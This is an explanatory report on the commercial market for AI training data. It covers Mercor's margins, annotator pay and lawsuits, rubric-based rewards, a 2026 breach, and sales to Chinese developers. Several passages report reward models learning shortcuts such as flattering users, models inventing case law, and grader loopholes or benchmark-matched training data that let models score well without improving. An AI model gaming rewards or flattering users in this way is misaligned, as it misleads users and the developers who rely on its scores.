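Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to annotators. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27 per cent in 2025 and 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It forecasts 46 per cent for 2027 and 56 per cent for 2030. If annotators' pay is the only direct cost, each $100 from a customer divides as follows:

| Period | Annotators receive | Mercor keeps |
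|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $73 | $27 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $67 | $33 |
| 2027 (forecast) | $54 | $46 |
| 2030 (forecast) | $44 | $56 |

Mercor has to pay for staff, recruitment and offices, and probably most of its computing, out of the $33 before it makes any profit. Foody writes that the company spends three times as much on inference, the running of AI models, as on employees' salaries. For American contractors, the $67 is worth less than the same amount in employee wages, because they pay both the employer's and the employee's share of payroll taxes and get no paid leave.

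Mercor's margin in 2025 was almost the same as the 26 per cent that Appen earned on its Google work, although Appen's raters earned about $14 an hour and many of Mercor's annotators earn several times that. Expert data therefore costs more mainly because experts are paid more. At a 33 per cent margin, an annotator on $45 an hour costs the developer about $67, and one on $150 costs about $224. These margins are averages and could be quite different on a particular project. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mercor's website described its charge as a flat percentage fee, but the rise in its margin from 27 to 33 per cent suggests that the percentage has changed or differs between services.

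Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million for annotators in six months. Mercor said in early 2026 that around 30,000 professionals worked on its platform each week, so the average would be roughly $525 per person per week. At $45 an hour, that is less than 12 hours' work. The estimate is crude, since the workforce probably grew during those months, but it suggests that most annotators work far less than full time on the platform. Foody's figure of more than five million experts in Mercor's network is an even poorer guide to how many people are working.

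Mercor could raise its margin to 56 per cent in several ways. For work it now sells for $100, it could cut pay by about a third, from $67 to $44. It could instead keep pay the same and charge $152, though large developers can take their business elsewhere. It could also sell the same work more than once, without cutting pay. A dataset that costs $67 to make and sells to two customers at $76 each also has a margin of 56 per cent. Mercor already advertises off-the-shelf data. The forecast alone does not show how much of the improvement the company expects from each method.

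### Why revenue and market figures mislead

In September 2025 Foody announced annualised revenue of $500 million, but Mercor's revenue for the whole year was about $360 million. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it exceeds the year's actual total when a company is growing fast. It is also an unreliable forecast of future revenue where customers cancel projects without warning.

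A second difficulty is what counts as revenue. Under American accounting rules, a company that controls a service before passing it to the customer records the full price, while one that only arranges the sale records its fee. If Mercor had recorded only what it kept, its revenue for the first half of 2026 would have been roughly $200 million instead of $614 million. TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports Mercor's defense that recording the full price is common practice, that audit firms recommend it, and that Surge AI and Scale AI also do it.

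Even if all three record the full price, ranking suppliers by their published figures would mean very little, because the figures cover different businesses and periods. Scale's revenue of just under $1 billion for 2025 includes software for companies and governments. Surge's most recent figure is for 2024. For Handshake, another expert marketplace, The Information reported annualised revenue from AI training of nearly $1 billion in 2026.

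Adding up suppliers' revenues to measure the market also counts some money twice, because suppliers buy from one another. Suppose a developer pays Scale $100 for programming data, Scale pays Mercor $80 for engineers, and Mercor pays the engineers $55. The two suppliers report $180 of revenue between them, although the developer spent only $100.

The Verge found "no good statistics" on developers' spending, but investors and people in the industry roughly estimated it at more than $10 billion for 2025, most of it from about five companies. Mercor and Scale reported about $1.4 billion between them that year. Adding Surge's 2024 revenue, at the higher estimate of $1.2 billion, makes about $2.6 billion. Smaller suppliers, outsourcing firms and growth at Surge could account for some of the difference, but the $10 billion estimate may also be too high, since the people who supply such estimates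 often benefit from a high figure.

Scale paid for one of the best-known forecasts, which Combs describes in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects the American data annotation market to reach $19 billion by 2030. That market includes work such as labelling photographs, so the forecast is not specific to language models. When Scale published the study, the US Department of Labor was considering making it easier for companies to use contract workers, which gave Scale a reason to show that the industry creates a lot of work.

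### From comparisons to rubrics

Comparisons do not record annotators' reasons, so a reward model can learn a shortcut, such as complimenting the user, more easily than it learns to check facts against reliable sources. The Verge reports that hiring experts to make the comparisons often produced answers that only sounded more expert. Models passed bar exams but invented case law. They improved much faster at programming, where software can run and test the code, and developers began paying professionals to write similar tests for other kinds of work.

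Dzieza (2026), in an investigation for *The Verge* and *New York Magazine*, describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people each wrote a prompt that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal answer, and a rubric listing what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other annotators then reviewed it. For some projects, annotators also write a "reasoning trace", which explains every step towards the answer as though a chatbot were thinking it through. The ideal answers and traces can serve as instruction data.

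OpenAI has published rubrics as part of a medical benchmark. For a question about an unresponsive neighbour, the model earns points for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR. That rubric has 16 other criteria, and the whole benchmark has nearly 50,000.

To turn a rubric into a training reward, the developer gives each criterion a number of points and has the grader check the answer against each one:

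reward = points earned / points available

For the tenant's question about the scuffed floor, a lawyer might award five points for explaining that landlords usually cannot charge for ordinary wear, three for advising the tenant to check local rules, and two for plain language. Citing a law that does not exist would lose five points. The short, accurate answer scores 10 out of 10, a reward of 1. If the longer answer explains ordinary wear in plain language but cites an invented statute and never mentions local rules, it scores 2 out of 10, a reward of 0.2, with no points for its warmth. The deduction only works if the grader can find out that the statute is invented.

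The model then makes several attempts at the prompt. In one common method, training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so training makes answers like the first two more likely and those like the last two less likely. If all four earn 1, the model has no difference to learn from. This explains why developers often ask for "stumpers", prompts that their current model gets wrong.

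Stumpers become harder to write as models improve. One annotator with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or language he asked about, and he was lucky to manage one. The others on the project had the same trouble, and the project ended. At a constant hourly rate, each rubric would have cost at least three times as much by then. A rubric can be reused on later models, but it is no longer useful for training them once they satisfy it every time.

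Rubrics are expensive to write. People who write them told The Verge that one can easily take ten hours or more. At $45 an hour and Mercor's current margin, ten hours would cost the developer about $670, as much as 67 human comparisons at $10 each or 670 at $1. People in the industry said that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At $670 each, 20,000 rubrics would cost about $13 million, which is consistent with Dzieza's report that suppliers compete for eight-figure contracts.

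Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the developer Cohere, doubts that this approach can cover everything people value. Pineau told The Verge that reinforcement learning "wants one reward function" and works poorly when values conflict. In the tenancy rubric, someone had to decide that an answer should lose two and a half times as many points for inventing a law as it gains for using plain language. A rubric makes such a decision visible, unlike a vote between two answers, but the decision is still one person's judgement.

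Developers still buy comparisons. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that demand for the older kinds of data was still increasing and that the new kinds complement them. Chen has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells both, but Anthropic's payments of $280 a task to engineers who compare code written by two models support it.

### Deeptune and the trade in training environments

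Some professional work is too long to fit into a prompt and an answer. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers act as colleagues in an invented company, with their own email accounts and calendars. They produce a hundred or more documents about an undertaking such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. A second team then writes tasks set in the invented company that the model fails, along with ideal answers and rubrics. Dzieza found a reference to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be many of these worlds.

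In July 2026 Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs training environments. Foody says Deeptune's team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. A model might learn to send an email there by opening a browser, starting a new message and filling it in. Aakash Sabharwal, Scale's vice-president of engineering, told The Verge that it is important to check more of these steps, not only whether the email arrived.

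Environments fit Mercor's margin forecast because an environment, such as a copy of an accounting program, costs little to sell again. But resale may save little while only about half a dozen companies buy training data in bulk. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use, so a supplier needs four or five customers for a shared environment to earn what one exclusive customer would pay. Mercor would gain much more from resale if thousands of ordinary businesses also became customers, as it hopes.

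It is uncertain whether developers will keep buying on this scale. Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told The Verge that if AI becomes truly general, developers should need less human data as their models improve. Kang saw the opposite happening in 2025, and Mercor's revenue has grown rapidly since. Foody says this is because what a model learns through reinforcement learning transfers only to fairly similar tasks, so each new field needs its own data. He has a commercial interest in this explanation, since Mercor sells data by the field. Even if Foody is right, developers could increasingly have models write the rubrics, as they already do for many prompts.

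### Working for "the client"

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives the top rate for annotators in its title, and Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* reports that Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making $10,000 a month, but most of the more than 30 workers in that investigation fared worse. They included screenwriters, designers and lawyers, some of whom blamed AI for the loss of their previous work.

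One former freelance journalist, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had moved into content marketing. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's site, but she closed the page because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she applied after receiving a message inviting her to. An AI called Melvin interviewed her. She signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Her managers called the developer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. She enjoyed the work, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. A later project was nearly identical, except that she also had to stump the model in the same time and earned $8 an hour less.

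Advertised rates are a poor guide to income. *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), a first-person essay by a television writer, describes a project that was meant to provide 20 hours of work a week for two months but provided 10 hours a week for two weeks. At a rate of $50 an hour, the annotator would have expected about $8,000 and earned $1,000.

Mercor's monitoring program, Insightful, records working time to the second, and Mercor can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Some annotators switched it off and worked unpaid to meet their targets. One retail expert's time limit for writing questions meant to stump a model fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned to ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for ideas, and used another chatbot to make the result sound more human. Suppliers say they need the software to count hours and catch this kind of cheating, but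 in her case the shorter deadline led to the cheating, and the software was easy to switch off.

Much of this instability starts with the developers. In the pattern that people across the industry described to Dzieza, a developer finds that its model is weak in chemistry, orders data from chemists, pauses the order while it tests the first batch, and then asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task longer, the supplier's margin shrinks at the price it quoted. Suppose Mercor charges $100 for a two-hour task and pays $36.50 an hour, which gives it the 27 per cent margin of 2025. If the task now takes two and a half hours, the margin falls to 9 per cent. To restore the margin without raising the price, Mercor must cut pay to $29.20 an hour or get annotators to work faster.

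Mercor's largest known pay cut came on a project for Meta, where about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project, citing "scope changes", and invited them to do the same job for $16. If Meta's price stayed the same and Mercor's margin had been 27 per cent, the cut would have raised the margin to about 44 per cent. Mercor might have gained nothing if Meta had negotiated a lower price, but neither company has said whether it did. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in states where the minimum was higher than the project's rate, but that people already working on the project there could continue.

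Secrecy also weakens annotators' bargaining position, because it leaves them with little to show the next supplier. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they improved models for "a top AI lab" in their field. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that annotators can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done.

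Workers who speak to reporters are probably unhappier than average, and Dzieza's interviews don't show how common each practice is. But a senior employee at a large supplier confirmed the basic arrangement, saying that suppliers "don't really make promises to people" because developers don't keep suppliers informed either.

### Contractors or employees

Suppliers usually treat annotators as independent contractors. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* explains that California law entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime, breaks and repayment of their expenses. Clarkson represents annotators in several of the lawsuits over their classification as contractors.

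California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent business of the same kind. The second is a particular problem for suppliers, because annotators produce what the suppliers sell. Mercor could argue that its business is matching experts with customers and that the experts produce the data. That argument seems inconsistent with recording the customer's whole payment as its own revenue, but accounting rules and employment law apply different tests, and a company can record the full payment without employing the people who do the work.

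The case against Scale has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former annotator, sued in December 2024, alleging that Scale took screenshots of annotators' computers and docked their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability and that the court has given preliminary approval. The settlement covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. The payment is little more than 1 per cent of Scale's 2025 revenue, and the settlement leaves the legal question open.

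The Department of Labor also investigated Scale but dropped the investigation in May 2025. On the same day, according to Gazetteer SF, a former employee who had started as a contractor sued Scale and its staffing firm, HireArt, over unpaid wages. In *The Recorder, “‘Hidden Workforce’”* (2026), a note on press coverage, the law firm Kaufman Dolowich describes suits over contractor status as still pending in California that July, and one of the firm's partners expects more suits.

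Surge's annotators sued the company in California in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports their allegation that Surge gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by calling them contractors. The suit was still open in December 2025.

Three proposed class actions against Mercor followed in the six months to March 2026. One alleges that an annotator accepted a project without knowing it involved recording sexually explicit scripts, then risked losing access to work if he refused. Another suit reached a federal court in Texas in May. In *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, Koo (2026) reports its claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, as Morse (2026) reports in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate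 Misclassification Suit*. Arbitration is private and usually handles workers' claims one at a time, so if the judge agrees, the class action could end without a public ruling on whether annotators are employees.

### What reclassification would cost

Sacra's *Surge AI labor misclassification risk* lists the likely extra costs for Surge as overtime, paid breaks, training time, expenses and closer supervision. Mercor would face the same kinds of costs. It now pays annotators $67 of every $100 it receives. An American employer's share of the main payroll taxes, 7.65 per cent of pay, would add about $5 and reduce Mercor's margin from 33 to 28 per cent. If all the extra costs came to 20 per cent of pay, the margin would be about 20 per cent.

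Paying for waiting time could cost far more. Annotators told Dzieza about evenings spent watching for tasks that other people would take within minutes. Because this waiting is unpaid, Mercor can keep far more people available than it needs. If it had to pay for half an hour of waiting with every hour of work, its labour cost would rise from $67 to about $100, erasing its margin. In practice, it would keep fewer people on call and give them steadier hours. Many annotators would welcome that, but others would lose the work altogether.

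Mercor would also try to raise its prices. If its costs rose by 20 per cent, it would have to charge $120 instead of $100 to keep its margin at 33 per cent. Developers might accept this if every supplier faced the same rule, since they would have nowhere cheaper to go for American experts. They would be less likely to accept it for work that people can do anywhere. Glenn Danas, a lawyer at Clarkson, points out that Uber needs drivers in a particular city, whereas a data supplier can recruit somewhere cheaper.

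The suppliers' main defence is that the work is flexible. Mercor says its contractors "choose when and how much to work", and its spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project-based work. The Oxford Economics study that Scale commissioned found that many annotators saw the work as a stepping stone in their careers. For a doctor who reviews answers on a free evening, contract work may be better than a job with fixed hours. The argument is less convincing for someone who has to answer a message at seven in the evening or lose the task, and who loses pay when they stop typing.

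## One supplier, rival customers: the Mercor breach and sales to Chinese developers

Mercor works for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time, so anyone who breaks into its systems may reach the plans of several competing developers. In March 2026, hackers broke in. That August, Forbes reported that Mercor and other American suppliers were also selling data to developers in China. Mercor's customers therefore had to worry about theft and about who else was buying, whereas Scale AI's customers had worried about a rival owning part of their supplier.

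### The breach

The hackers got in through LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect their applications to AI models. Reports attribute the tampering with LiteLLM to TeamPCP, a group that plants malware in code many other programs depend on (Fortune, 2026). TechInformed traces the campaign from Trivy, a security scanner, on 19 March to LiteLLM on 24 March. The infected version collected login credentials and was active for only about 40 minutes, according to AllMind's *After data breach, $10B valued startup Mercor is having a month*, a machine-written summary of a press report.

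The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) noted that Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had hit it. Mercor told The Record that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and was investigating with outside experts, but declined to say whether anyone had taken customers' or annotators' data.

Almost everything else comes from the hackers. Lapsus$, an older group that may have been working with TeamPCP, claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* lists a 211-gigabyte user database, 939 gigabytes of source code and 3 terabytes of stored files, including video interviews and passports. If the list is accurate, the stored files made up nearly three quarters of the total. But size is a poor guide to the damage, because video takes up a lot of space and a developer's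 entire set of rubrics might fit in a few megabytes.

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of annotators talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples suggest that the group had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had everything it listed.

A supplier's records about its annotators can also contain its customers' secrets. Annotators who sued Mercor allege that the breach exposed screenshots of their computers. A screenshot taken during a project could show the customer's prompts and guidelines as well as the annotator's private messages.

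The hackers reportedly offered the data for $1 million on a non-exclusive basis, so they could sell it again. *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, an essay by the law student Kannegieter for the newsletter ChinaTalk, compares that price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays annotators every day. The price would be a bargain if the files held much finished training data, but Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside knew how much they held. Kannegieter expects Chinese developers to try to get the data but gives no evidence that any did.

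### Meta's suspension and the lawsuits

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed how developers build their models. OpenAI began an investigation. In late July, 茄子 reported, citing Wired, that Meta had still not resumed work. Meta could wait because it owned nearly half of Scale AI. Mercor's revenue kept growing without Meta's business.

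Five annotators had sued by April. Their allegations, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cover recorded job interviews and facial biometric data as well as the screenshots. One proposed class action in California goes beyond the breach and accuses Mercor of illegally sharing background checks with its partners. Plaintiffs also allege that Mercor trained customers' models on material that other companies may own. If so, a developer could have trained its model on another company's documents without knowing it. Mercor said it strongly disputed "the speculative claims in these lawsuits".

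In November, Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a long article on the data trade, still listed the lawsuits and Meta's suspension among the industry's troubles. It also stated the 4-terabyte figure as fact, although it came from the hackers.

### American suppliers in China

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that China's six largest AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American suppliers. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says two data-labelling entrepreneurs gave Forbes this figure, based on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Those executives presumably know what their own companies spend but must guess about the other four.

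The known sales, by AfterQuery and Mercor, make up only 15 to 20 per cent of the estimate. AfterQuery, a young American supplier, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor got about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from them, which works out at $6 million to $12 million, or $25 million to $50 million over a year. Surge AI is large enough to supply much of the rest, but it has published no figure.

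The reports agree more on which suppliers sell to Chinese developers than on the products sold. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises a ChinaTalk investigation that linked nine suppliers to Chinese developers: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The strength of the evidence varied by company. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold training environments for software engineering to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages between Mercor and an Alibaba employee about purchases, but did not identify what Alibaba bought.

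SemiAnalysis believes Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. But a supplier told Huxiu that Moonshot rarely buys data from outside. Both accounts could be right if Moonshot made a few large purchases abroad that a Chinese supplier would not hear about.

Tencent wanted to buy data covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI, according to Roko's Basilisk. The last two worry American politicians most, though ChinaTalk did not establish that the reported sales included cybersecurity. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said that suppliers who want government contracts should stop helping companies that the Pentagon has linked to China's military. The New York Post reported in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) that Surge, Mercor,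 AfterQuery and Turing had not answered its questions.

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, did reply in December, after founders of the competing suppliers Micro1 and Scale AI publicly attacked the company. According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Foody confirmed that Mercor had Chinese customers, said they provided less than 1 per cent of its revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The second-quarter figure was at least twice that. Sales to China may have fallen, Mercor's other sales may have grown faster, or the two figures may cover different periods.

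Mercor seems to want more business from Chinese developers. It plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win them as customers, two people with knowledge of the plan told Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Appen, which lost Google's contract in 2024, was already serving more Chinese developers, The Information reported.

### Custom and stock datasets

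Whether such sales hurt American developers depends largely on whether the Chinese customers get the same data. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told Huxiu that the company designs some datasets with one developer for that developer's use alone, and can deliver others to several customers and spread the cost of experts, software and review among them. Forbes also described standardised datasets that suppliers offer to more than one buyer.

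Suppose 2,000 accounting tasks would raise any leading model's success rate at accounting from 40 to 55 per cent. A developer that buys them exclusively gains a 15-point lead, which lasts until a competitor commissions similar tasks. If three developers buy the same tasks, the supplier is paid three times and the customers of all three get better accounting, but no developer has a lead because all three models reach 55 per cent. Each developer still has a reason to buy, because one that refused would fall 15 points behind the others.

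Developers that trail the leader gain most from a ready-made dataset. The leader may have spent months learning which kinds of task improve a model, and the tasks on sale reflect some of that work. Forbes similarly reported that ready-made data could shorten the time Chinese developers spend testing training methods.

Suppliers can resell rubrics and environments more easily than preference comparisons, which are tied to one model's answers. As the trade has moved towards rubrics and environments, suppliers have had more work that is worth selling twice. They also have a motive to resell it. A developer that has bought 100,000 items can rework them into 300,000 by itself, so the supplier has to find another customer to earn more from the same work.

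An exclusive contract protects the dataset better than the knowledge used to make it. Accountants who have written tasks for one developer can write new ones for its competitor, and the supplier's managers remember which designs worked. A supplier could therefore sell a rival something very close to a customer's data and still truthfully say that it had never resold that data. This makes the dispute between Mercor and its critics hard for outsiders to settle, especially since the contracts are private. The critics also compete with Mercor for the same customers.

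Models trained on the same stock data should become somewhat more alike. If a legal rubric gives points for a confident tone, training on it pushes every model towards that tone. If a grader has a loophole, several companies' models may learn to exploit it, and comparing those models with each other would not reveal the fault. This is a prediction from how the training works, not a measured result. The models still differ in their pretraining and in everything else their developers buy or make, so one shared dataset of a few thousand tasks probably changes little. It would be a bigger concern if a handful of suppliers sold most of the environments for office work to every developer.

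### China's own suppliers

Chinese developers also buy data from domestic suppliers. For years many of them trained on the output of stronger models, mostly foreign, which was cheap and brought them most of the way to the leaders' performance. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a critical account of the Chinese data market published on 22 November, argues that this reliance left China without a healthy data industry of its own when foreign developers tightened access to their models. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all bought more data from outside suppliers in 2026. Huxiu's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026) reports that ByteDance moved data buying and checking into a new company-level department in August.

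Former employees of the developers founded several of the new suppliers. People from ByteDance's model team started Zhineng Zhishi, and people from the developer MiniMax started Copula Lab. Li Kuan, who used to work on Alibaba's models, founded UniPat AI. In September, when UniPat was less than a year old, reports said it was about to raise some $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Alibaba was expected to lead the investment and Tencent to join it. UniPat's other customers would then be buying from a company partly owned by two of their competitors, whereas Scale's customers had worried about one, Meta.

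Prices vary widely with the kind of work. The first two rows below come from people in the industry. The others are for one order of 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The dollar amounts assume 6.8 yuan to the dollar.

| Item | Yuan | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Record of a real user's behaviour | 1,000–3,000 | $150–$440 |
| Complete record of a complex work task | about 10,000 | about $1,500 |
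| Question and answer: price the developer paid | 50 | $7.40 |
| Same item: price to the second contractor | 30 | $4.40 |
| Same item: price to campus agents and group organisers | 12–15 | $1.80–$2.20 |
| Same item: pay for the student who did it | 1.5–3 | $0.22–$0.44 |

The student received 3 to 6 per cent of what the developer paid, whereas Mercor's annotators receive about two thirds. At the student's rate of pay, nobody could afford to research a medical answer. The developer usually inspected only 3 to 5 per cent of a delivery, so the contractors polished the first 5 per cent and had software fill in the rest. Random checks should easily expose this, because if 95 per cent of the items are padding, two items chosen at random will both be genuine only once in 400 times. The trick works only if the buyer checks the front of the file or cannot recognise padding.

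Other suppliers run foreign models in bulk, clean up their step-by-step reasoning and sell the result as advanced reasoning data. A purchasing manager told Huxiu that outside suppliers are useful partly because they distance the developer from legally doubtful work, for instance where copyright or privacy is concerned. A developer that buys such reasoning data may be training on Claude's or ChatGPT's answers without having asked for them, or at least without a record of asking.

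Huxiu puts the budget for the most advanced data in China at one to two billion yuan (at most about $300 million). That is well below the $500 million that six Chinese developers supposedly spend with American suppliers alone. Huxiu may be leaving out foreign purchases or simpler kinds of data, but the gap is another reason to treat the Forbes figure as a rough guess.

### Training with and without the data

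Chinese developers have begun to check suppliers by ablation, which means training a model once with a dataset and once without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. This shows whether the data itself improves the model, which developers cannot learn by inspecting the data.

Mercor has published a simple test of this kind. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks for training Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model. Anyone can download the model, so the test is not evidence of a sale to Alibaba. On 480 separate tasks, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.1 to 27.3 per cent, or from about 77 tasks to 131. Chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points on 480 tasks, so a gain of 11 is convincing. It is less clear how much of the gain came from using Mercor's tasks in particular. A stricter test would have trained a second copy of the model on the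 same number of tasks from another supplier.

A developer with ten suppliers faces a harder problem, because most of them will contribute a point or less. Detecting gains that small takes larger tests or repeated training runs, and both cost money. Many buyers save money by testing on a very small model, or just by reading some of the data. People in the Chinese industry say that one developer may find a batch useful that another finds useless. Both may be right, since data that teaches a weak model a great deal may contain nothing new for a strong one.

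Overlap between datasets can also make useful data look worthless. Suppose two suppliers have sold a developer much the same collection of legal tasks. Removing either collection barely changes the model, because the other still covers the subject, but removing both would make the model worse at law. The more off-the-shelf data suppliers sell, the more often this will happen.

According to Huxiu, some suppliers publish a benchmark that most models fail, then sell training material drawn from the same source. A model trained on that material will do well on the benchmark whether or not it has improved at anything else. Developers can avoid this by testing on private tasks written by people unconnected with the supplier.

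Suppliers whose data fails these tests face permanent exclusion. The threat is useful because, according to Huxiu, personal connections win many orders and some suppliers privately promise shares to people who influence purchases. A buyer who has accepted such a promise can praise a dataset, but will find it harder to explain away a training run that shows no gain. Blacklisting works less well against subcontractors. The developer that paid 50 yuan per answer can exclude the company it bought from, but may never learn who accepted the work for 12 yuan.

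## Public preference datasets with named suppliers: what openness lets researchers measure

Training a model with and without a supplier's data is a good test of that data, but outsiders can run this test only on published data. A few organisations publish their data and say who made it. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the chip company NVIDIA bought through Scale AI. For a larger successor, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA also hired Translated, a translation company. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced PRISM, for which researchers led from the University of Oxford recruited people through Prolific.

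Meta's Community Alignment, the subject of *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), is the largest of the four datasets. Meta reports the annotators' pay ($28 to $90 an hour) and reproduces their instructions, but it describes the supplier only as "a machine learning data labeling platform".

| Dataset | Supplier | Annotators | Size | Annotators per item |
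|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | About 1,000, all in the US | 10,681 pairs of answers | At least 3 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Scale AI and Translated | More than 6,400 in 77 countries and regions | 40,476 pairs | 3 to 5 |
| PRISM | Prolific | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 ratings | 1 |
| Community Alignment | Not named | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |

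### Two kinds of instructions

Under NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then said which answer was better and by how much, and wrote a short reason. On programming tasks they also considered whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. They had to skip any prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which would include the tenant's question about the scuffed floor. A developer building a tenancy assistant can see from the guidelines that this dataset will not help much. By contrast, Surge AI's ban on medical advice became public only through a leak.

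PRISM deliberately gave participants no guidance on what makes an answer good. They wrote their own prompts and rated answers by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". Community Alignment told annotators to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". Both datasets record what people like, so disagreement is part of what the researchers wanted to measure. It may be a fault in NVIDIA's data, which record how people apply a standard.

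### How filtering raises agreement

For NVIDIA's first dataset, HelpSteer (2023), about 200 American annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Each answer in the dataset had only one rater. HelpSteer2 used three per answer and added two more when the original three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale.

NVIDIA measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, like Krippendorff's alpha, and counts a two-point gap four times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale AI clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept only the three closest ratings of each answer. It reached 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the prompts on which those three ratings were still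 more than two points apart. In total, the two companies discarded about half of the annotations, which roughly doubled the cost of each one they kept.

Clearer instructions probably explain part of the improvement, but some of it comes from the filtering itself. Suppose five annotators choose between two answers by tossing coins. At least three of them will always make the same choice, so keeping the three closest votes turns random votes into perfect agreement. The effect in HelpSteer2 was much smaller because most answers had only three ratings before filtering. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a kappa of 0.89, also calculated after filtering, which may have raised it in the same way. Neither figure is comparable with the 72.6 per cent agreement rate among InstructGPT's annotators, which is not corrected for chance.

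Community Alignment lets anyone measure how far ten or more people differ on the same question. PRISM and Anthropic's 2022 dataset don't allow this, because each PRISM participant wrote different prompts and Anthropic's dataset has only one annotator per prompt.

Individuals are also inconsistent in their own preferences. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, who talked to four models at once, then both rated and ranked them in the same session. Participants ranked their highest-rated model first only 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. A developer should not expect two strangers to agree on a similar choice much more often than one person's ratings and rankings agree.

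### The price of reliability

Suppose each annotator matches a reference judgement 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of three is correct when all three are correct or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Using three annotators per pair instead of one triples the developer's price and raises the share of correct labels from 70 to 78.4 per cent. Five annotators would raise it to 83.7 per cent at five times the price of one. At $1 a judgement, 10,000 pairs cost $10,000 with one annotator each and give 7,000 correct labels. With three annotators each, they cost $30,000 and give 7,840, so each additional correct label costs about $24.

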